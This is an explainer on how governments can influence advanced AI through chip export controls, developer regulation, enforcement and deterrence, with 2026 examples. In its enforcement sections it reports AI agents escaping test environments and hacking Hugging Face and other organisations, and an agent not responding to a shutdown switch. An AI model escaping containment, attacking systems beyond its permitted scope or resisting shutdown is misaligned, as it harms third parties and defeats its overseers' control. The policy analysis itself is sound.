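# What states can do about advanced AI: regulation, funding, ownership, alliances, agreements and standards

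## What states can act on, and the kinds of action open to them

Governments can influence the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by writing rules for developers, restricting trade in computer chips, paying for research, buying AI systems, taking stakes in companies and negotiating with one another. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies build almost all of them. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the Stanford University institute HAI, counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which industry alone produced 87 and academia alone produced one. A state that wants to influence the technology must therefore act on companies, on what they need or on other states, unless it builds its own systems.

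A state lever is a kind of action a government can take to change who develops advanced AI, how fast, how safely or for whom. Governments aim many of these levers at frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general models of their time. Training produces model weights, the numbers a model learns, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Once a developer publishes those weights, no government can reliably recall the copies.

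### Why states act

A developer earns the revenue from its model, while strangers may be harmed if a customer uses it to break into a hospital's network. Economists call such harms externalities, and they are the usual reason for regulating chemicals, aircraft or banks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list four catastrophic harms from AI: people lose control of the systems, malicious or careless users misuse them, great powers fight over them, or a harmful regime makes itself permanent. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes building superhuman AI soon would probably cause human extinction. Many researchers reject that forecast, but a government can act against hacking or weapons without taking a view on extinction.

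States also want the military strength and economic growth that AI promises, and they fear a rival's lead. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, attached motives of this sort to every US measure they reviewed: strengthening the home industry, keeping the technology available for national security, learning what particular projects can do, and weakening a rival or depriving it of information. These motives are in tension with the wish to prevent harm, since money for faster development can raise the very risks that safety rules aim to lower, and fear of a rival encourages states to race. A single measure can serve mixed aims. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced new chip restrictions in November 2026, it spoke of both promoting American technology worldwide and keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten US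 security.

### What AI is made from, and who holds it

An advanced model needs chips, data centres, electricity, data, algorithms, skilled people and capital. Chips give states the most control, because so few firms can make them. An AI chip combines processor circuits on silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. *Data on AI chip components* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks the supply of all three.

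US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI, though TSMC's US expansion began operating in 2025. The Dutch firm ASML alone sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms supply much of the remaining equipment and many of the chemicals, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory. A stage held by so few firms or states is called a chokepoint, because controlling it gives power over the rest of the supply chain. China's need for foreign memory shows how much one such stage can matter. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei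 cannot get foreign memory.

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, is easiest to count in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached 17.1 million, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI also calculates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that a Chinese company's chips do not belong to the Chinese government, and that a company may build its data centres outside its home country.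 A government usually acts on the hardware through its power over the owner or over the territory where the machines are located.

The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but the number doesn't show how large they are. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Electricity limits all data centres. Those used for AI can draw 29.6 gigawatts worldwide, which Stanford HAI compares with New York state's peak demand. The Gulf states can offer energy, building sites and large sovereign funds, but during the war in Iran in April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

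States have less control over data and algorithms. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, which no single state controls. Stanford HAI cites projections that, under certain assumptions, the stock of human-written text could run out between 2026 and 2032. Researchers publish many algorithms openly. China publishes the most AI papers and receives the most citations, and it produced 41 of the hundred most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. But companies increasingly keep the newest methods private, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

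Visa policy can speed or slow the movement of skilled people. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person. Investment in AI infrastructure, which Epoch AI estimates at close to $1 trillion a year, is larger than any state's research budget.

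Countries produce very different numbers of models from these inputs. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from France and the United Kingdom, although the underlying list is selected by hand and not exhaustive. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the EU's share of world compute at under 5%. This figure is rough, since the newsletter gives China 15% where Epoch AI finds about 10%. The EU's strengths are ASML and a large market whose rules foreign developers must follow to sell there. The UK has built up expertise through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

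### Four resources of government

A state's own resources limit what it can do as much as its place in the supply chain does. In *Tools of Government*, Hood (1983), a British scholar of public administration, sorted policy instruments by the resource each one uses: nodality, authority, treasure or organisation. Nodality is the ability to give and receive information that a state has because it is at the centre of many networks. Authority is the legal power to command, forbid, license and judge. Treasure is money and whatever else the state can exchange, and organisation is its own staff, land, buildings and equipment. Margetts (2015), in *Citizens, Governments and Information in a Changing Digital World*, treats any policy as a mixture of the four and rates information as the least burdensome for citizens.

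Governments use each resource both as an "effector", to change the world outside, and as a "detector", to find out what is happening there (Page and McLean, 2025, *Christopher Hood*). For example, a government can use its authority to forbid the release of a model or to compel a developer to hand over test results. For AI, detection is often the weaker of the two. Several leading developers no longer disclose the size of their models or training data, so officials start out knowing less than the firms they oversee.

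The main levers on advanced AI fall under Hood's headings as follows, with "information" standing for nodality and "money" for treasure.

| Lever | Main resource | What the state does | Other resources it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers | Authority | Sets duties and punishes breaches | Organisation, information |
| Export controls and other denial of compute | Authority | Forbids or licenses the supply of chips, tools or computing services | Information |
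| Emergency orders and seizure | Authority | Commands a company or takes its property | Organisation, money |
| State ownership | Money | Buys shares in a company | Authority |
| Public research funding | Money | Pays universities, laboratories or firms for research | Information |
| State-run AI projects | Organisation | Builds systems with its own staff and machines | Money |
| Acquisition for the state's own use | Money | Buys or commissions AI systems | Organisation |
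| Alliances and supply-chain coalitions | Information | Coordinates controls and investment with partners | Authority, money |
| Testing, incident reporting and information-sharing | Information | Examines models, collects reports and passes on warnings | Organisation, authority |
| Treaties and other agreements | Authority | Accepts limits in return for limits on others, and checks that they comply | Information, organisation |
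| Technical standards | Information | Helps experts and firms to agree on common methods | Authority, where a law relies on the standard |

Some placements are debatable. Seizure with full compensation, for instance, uses money almost as much as authority. The scheme also fits a government's dealings with its own society better than its dealings with foreign governments, over which it has no authority. Hood himself asked whether sorting tools was any more useful than collecting stamps, and concluded that the scheme probably had limited practical use beyond making sense of complexity.

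### Earlier catalogues of levers

Fischer and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, drew up one of the first lists of policy levers for AI. They ranked ten US levers by how likely the government was to use them for national security. Research funding came first, followed by limits on foreign investment, export controls, stricter visa checks and wider visa routes. The lower ranks included secrecy orders on patents, screening of papers before publication, the Defense Production Act (a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to supply goods for national defence) and antitrust enforcement. The "born secret" doctrine, which dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it, came last. They thought a version for AI was very unlikely and perhaps unconstitutional.

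The list covers only existing US law that bears directly on people and firms in the United States, so it leaves out diplomacy, intelligence, military action and new statutes. It also describes the law as of 2021, when the Commerce Department had placed new controls on very few emerging technologies. Five years later, the department was regulating the rental of chips in data centres around the world.

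Matthijs Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI governance* (2023), has a wider scope. It divides research into work on the problem, work on the options and concrete proposals. It also sorts levers by the actor that holds them: governments, but also AI companies, chip suppliers, standards bodies, international organisations and the public. The review organises and lists the literature without going into each topic, and Maas estimated that it captured at best about 70% of the relevant work.

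Another approach ranks levers by how much control they give the state. Under soft nationalisation, the state gains increasing control over private developers without a transfer of ownership. Writers on the subject rank US options from ordinary oversight, through limits on research and customers, to government shareholdings. *The Policy Playbook*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, instead matches US technology policies to strategic goals.

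Barnett and Scher describe four overall strategies. In "Light-Touch", private firms continue with little interference. In "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", states hold back one another's projects by threatening to damage them. In "Off Switch and Halt", states jointly build the means to stop dangerous development, and eventually do so. The same tool can serve opposite ends. For example, control over chips could protect an American lead or enforce a worldwide halt. "Off Switch and Halt" is the only scenario that Barnett and Scher rate as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war alike. These ratings are their own judgements and depend heavily on the view that nobody yet knows how to keep superhuman AI under control.

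### Six questions to ask of any lever

To judge whether a measure will work, it helps to ask how quickly it takes effect, how far it reaches, what the state must know to use it, what its legal basis is, whether it can be reversed, and how rivals will respond. The chip restrictions of November 2026 illustrate some possible answers. US rules already limited the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but it was less clear how they applied when such a company rented the same chips in a third country's data centre.

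BIS announced the new rule on 15 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that it took effect on 19 November, with public comment to follow. Getting to the announcement was slower. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a split between agencies over whether to issue the rule at all. Even when a government can act quickly, the practical effects can take much longer. For example, it can sign a research grant in a day and wait years for the result.

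According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a US licence if it knows that covered chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. TPP, the US export-control measure of a chip's power, is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

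Applying the rule requires knowing who is renting. BIS makes suppliers responsible for this, and they must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and treat missing information as a warning sign. Officials themselves know little about where chips go. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and a note from the Federal Reserve (2026) gives its figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound.

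The rule's legal basis is open to doubt, which makes it easier to challenge in court. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale reads the rule as expanding the authority BIS claims under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

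It may also be easier to reverse. The same document rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration framework for chip exports that BIS had already said it would not enforce. Rescinding a rule does not always restore the earlier situation, because companies may have moved their data centres or found other suppliers in the meantime.

Rivals can evade a state's measures, copy them, find substitutes or retaliate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The November rule adds licence requirements for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

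## Rules for AI developers and their enforcement

Governments can influence frontier developers most directly by writing rules for them. Such a rule needs a test of which developers it covers, a set of duties, a way for the regulator to check compliance, and a sanction for developers that don't comply. If one part fails, the others become much less effective. For example, a heavy fine does little if the regulator never learns of the breach.

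An incident in July 2026 became the first serious test of these laws. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment it believed was isolated. Hundreds of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. On 30 July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI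 Act violation in the EU* (2026). In both cases the harm came from testing, whereas legislators had written most AI rules with products on the market in mind.

### How laws decide which developers to cover

Legislators usually want to regulate only the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that danger directly, so laws use training compute, revenue or capability as proxies.

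The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the numbers in the model's weights) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data.

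DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations of training compute. That is a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, yet the model rivalled leading American systems of its time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Newer models have long overtaken it, but it is still above the EU's threshold.

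A fixed threshold for training compute covers more ordinary models every year as compute grows, while better training methods let capable models fall below it. It also excludes the compute a model uses after training, when it works on a problem for longer. The EU act partly addresses these problems by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and letting a developer argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

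Revenue thresholds protect start-ups. SB 53, for example, reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a developer can build a dangerous model without having any customers. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product to sell. Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 that is meant to close this gap. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget is above $1 billion. It would still not cover a small group that downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

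Capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about, but it is also the hardest to apply. One bill in the US Congress defines superintelligence partly as AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A developer can establish whether a model has this capability only by testing it after it is built, and testing has its own risks. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an exercise meant to measure their hacking skills.

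Laws also differ over when duties begin. The EU act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about its reach. Article 55 supports the wider reading because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. If the narrower reading prevails, a developer could run its most dangerous systems internally for months before most of the act applied to them.

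### What the laws require

The EU act imposes the broadest duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. They must have these models tested by outside experts, monitor them after release and report serious incidents. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. The act's separate rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027.

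California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mostly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The developer largely sets its own safety standard, so it can lower its risk of a breach by promising less. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so this clause does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their own developer, but only outside tests designed to provoke deception and only where the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

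New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois has added another law, SB 315, and California has since enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern outside checks on developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 provided for state-approved private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors.

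Chinese regulators act earlier. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Official guidance asks developers to test a model on at least 2,000 questions and to show that it refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The assessment and registration requirements give the state control over market entry that no American regulator has, but officials use it mainly to restrict what models write. The 2023 rules exempt developers that do not serve the Chinese public, which excludes much internal research.

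South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above its compute threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is only about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

| Law | Which developers it covers | What the regulator receives | Main sanction |
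|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Documents, incident reports and, on demand, access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on market access |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
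| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's generative AI measures | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration before launch | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Results of risk management | Up to 30 million won |

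Under all these laws, regulators get most of their information from the developers. The EU has the strongest means of checking it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents from a provider under Article 91 and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Engineers and contractors can also report anonymously through a secure inbox.

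### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It began with its mildest power, requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office.

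The Commission sent questions about the escaped agents in October, and sent OpenAI and Anthropic more on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. She said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

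The European Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined either company.

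American authorities have mostly turned to older, general laws. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency intends to question senior executives under oath. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, so its case would probably depend on what the companies told customers or whether they took reasonable precautions.

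California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of its complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. These older laws are broad enough to cover careless testing, whether or not it meets SB 53's definition of an incident. They also let a court order a company to change its conduct and give up profits. The California Attorney General's Office argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments, a legal version of the economists' argument about externalities.

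The penalties could be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents on more than 80 occasions, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as one per misleading statement. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

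Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware). At least eight other states are suing over harm that they say ChatGPT has done to children and other users. Private groups can sue under the same statutes. Four non-profits filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. General laws give courts great flexibility, but developers cannot tell in advance exactly what these laws require, and a judgment may take years.

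### What it would take to deter a large developer

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $50 billion a year, and a safety evaluation would delay its next model by a month. The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, while a month's sales are worth about $4.2 billion. If the delay cost the developer all those sales, skipping the evaluation would be more profitable even if the developer were certain to be fined.

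That is the worst case, because a developer keeps selling its older models during a delay and only part of its revenue is profit. At a 20% profit margin, the month is worth $0.83 billion to the developer, and a 56% chance of paying the maximum fine would be enough to deter it. If detection were certain, the maximum fine would deter the developer as long as its profit margin stayed below 36%. However, a developer in a close race may value a month's lead far above the profit it brings.

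The power to exclude a developer from a market changes the chance of detection needed to deter it from breaking the rules. The table shows that chance, assuming the EU accounts for a fifth of the developer's sales and can exclude it for six months or a year.

| Penalty if caught | Needed if the month is worth $4.2 billion in lost sales | Needed if only a 20% profit margin counts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | No chance is high enough | 56% |
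| Fine and six months out of the EU market | 64% | 33% |
| Fine and a year out of the EU market | 36% | 24% |

Being shut out of a market costs a developer more the longer it lasts, while the law caps fines. A regulator can lift the ban once the developer complies, which gives the company a reason to comply quickly. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. If a developer needs clearance before it can sell at all, it cannot start selling sooner by skipping the test.

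In practice, "detection" requires the regulator to notice the breach, prove it and be willing to impose the full penalty. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance of all three is 34%. Willingness may be the least likely of the three. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million on Google under another law, President Donald Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Customers who depend on a model would also resist its removal.

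American state fines are much weaker. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes of the same developer's sales. The law's force must come mainly from publicity, whistleblowers and the use other courts can make of its disclosures. Threats to sales do little to prevent careless testing of a model that the developer doesn't plan to sell. An injunction against the research, or personal liability for executives, would do more in that case.

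### What Congress could choose

Federal policy so far relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies accept "robust internal controls". The accord also provides for internal and external auditors. Because it is voluntary, a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard.

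Several proposals in Congress would replace AI developers' voluntary commitments with legal requirements, and they differ most over who could block a model's release. A Senate draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge a block in federal court, and the draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, which developers now submit to voluntarily. By late September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

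Anthropic's draft bill would make stopping a model much harder. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has done damage on that scale, although the test concerns future risk, not past harm. The draft would also require outside evaluators to review each developer regularly and to report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours.

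The AI Kill Switch Act gives more responsibility to the developer, which would have to keep a means of suspending or shutting down its models. The Act depends on this switch working, but Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond when staff activated such a switch. In California, Newsom has ordered research into the problem.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most restrictive proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt the training, modification and fine-tuning of systems above 10^25 operations until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. The secretary would adjust the threshold each year. Companies could not release new systems during the pause. People who recklessly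 breached certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that a company cannot absorb as a business cost. At today's scale, the initial threshold would stop work on many models that nobody thinks are close to superintelligence.

The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for AI legislation but did not make it likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require the support of roughly 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The Republican senator Ted Cruz has said that he hopes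 for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to the Florida television station WFTV. A modest bill on testing and incident reports therefore has a better chance than a ban.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want a special committee on AI, while incoming chairs of existing committees have lobbied to protect their jurisdiction. The parties have not settled whether a federal law should override state laws. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking her FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and she may proceed without her Republican co-author. States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio, so more officials are in a position to bring suits like California's.

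### The case against such rules

Opponents argue that rules slow developers down, and that if American developers wait for evaluators while Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead without becoming safer. This objection is strong against a long national pause but weaker against testing that takes weeks, since the laws above cover only a handful of companies. Some of those companies have asked for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed. A binding rule would let each of them slow down without falling behind the others. It would not bind a Chinese developer unless that developer sold in the same market or its own government adopted a similar rule.

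OpenAI's leaders have made a different argument, that broad access itself helps make AI safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI with cars, which society made safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. The comparison supports rules as much as it opposes them, because seat-belt and traffic laws are compulsory. It works best for harms that are small and frequent enough for society to learn from, since society might not get the chance to learn from a single catastrophe.

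Another danger is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Anthropic's draft raises some concern because it would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model and override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yet its thresholds would exempt small rivals and place the burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors, whereas incumbents usually use regulation to burden smaller rivals. Legislators can reduce the danger by keeping stricter state laws in force, as Trahan's revision would, and by preventing developers from choosing their own evaluators.

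The objection with the most evidence is that regulators know less than the companies they regulate. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, and Virkkunen has admitted how much her officials did not know. A panel of 60 independent experts now supports them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, but the panel cannot monitor laboratories daily. Defenders of regulation reply that officials' ignorance is a reason to compel disclosure, and that a law can put the burden of proving a model's safety on its developer.

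California's lawsuit shows a problem with that reply. The state's count of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. If admissions lead to lawsuits, other developers may look less hard for such incidents or describe them more vaguely. Regulators of other dangerous industries have faced the same problem, and they usually respond by punishing concealment much more severely than promptly reported errors. A $1 million fine for failing to report is too small to be a severe punishment for a company with $50 billion in sales.

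## Export controls and other ways to deny a rival computing power

A state's rules for developers don't bind a foreign developer that sells nothing in its territory. The state can still limit what that developer builds by denying it the chips it needs. This works only while the state, alone or with partners, controls a part of the chip supply chain that the rival cannot soon replace. The United States controls the design of AI chips and much of the technology for making them.

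### How a chip control works

The main category of chips controlled by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough, so a designer cannot avoid the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones. A company needs a licence to ship a covered chip to a listed country. Officials reject almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but they have room to approve applications under "case-by-case review".

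TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls their export through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology or equipment. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking machines under their own laws.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also restrict a single company's exports without issuing a new public rule. It sends the company an "is-informed" letter stating that a named export now needs a licence. Officials can use export law against a domestic developer as well as a foreign buyer.

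Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction and bar the offender from dealing in US goods. Even a fine that grows with the deal may be too small. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts resale prices at up to one and a half or two times the manufacturer's price, and assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. On those figures, a smuggler who buys $100 million of servers gains $50–100 million and faces an expected fine of $50 million. Smuggling therefore breaks even at the lower resale price and makes an expected profit of $50 million at the higher one. The threat of prison is a much weaker deterrent for a broker in Shenzhen, where selling these chips is legal, than for one in California.

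A rival can get around export controls by smuggling chips, renting them in another country or making its own. It can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a method known as distillation. Customs officers can search for chips but not for rented computing time, and chip controls don't stop a developer from collecting a foreign model's outputs.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licences

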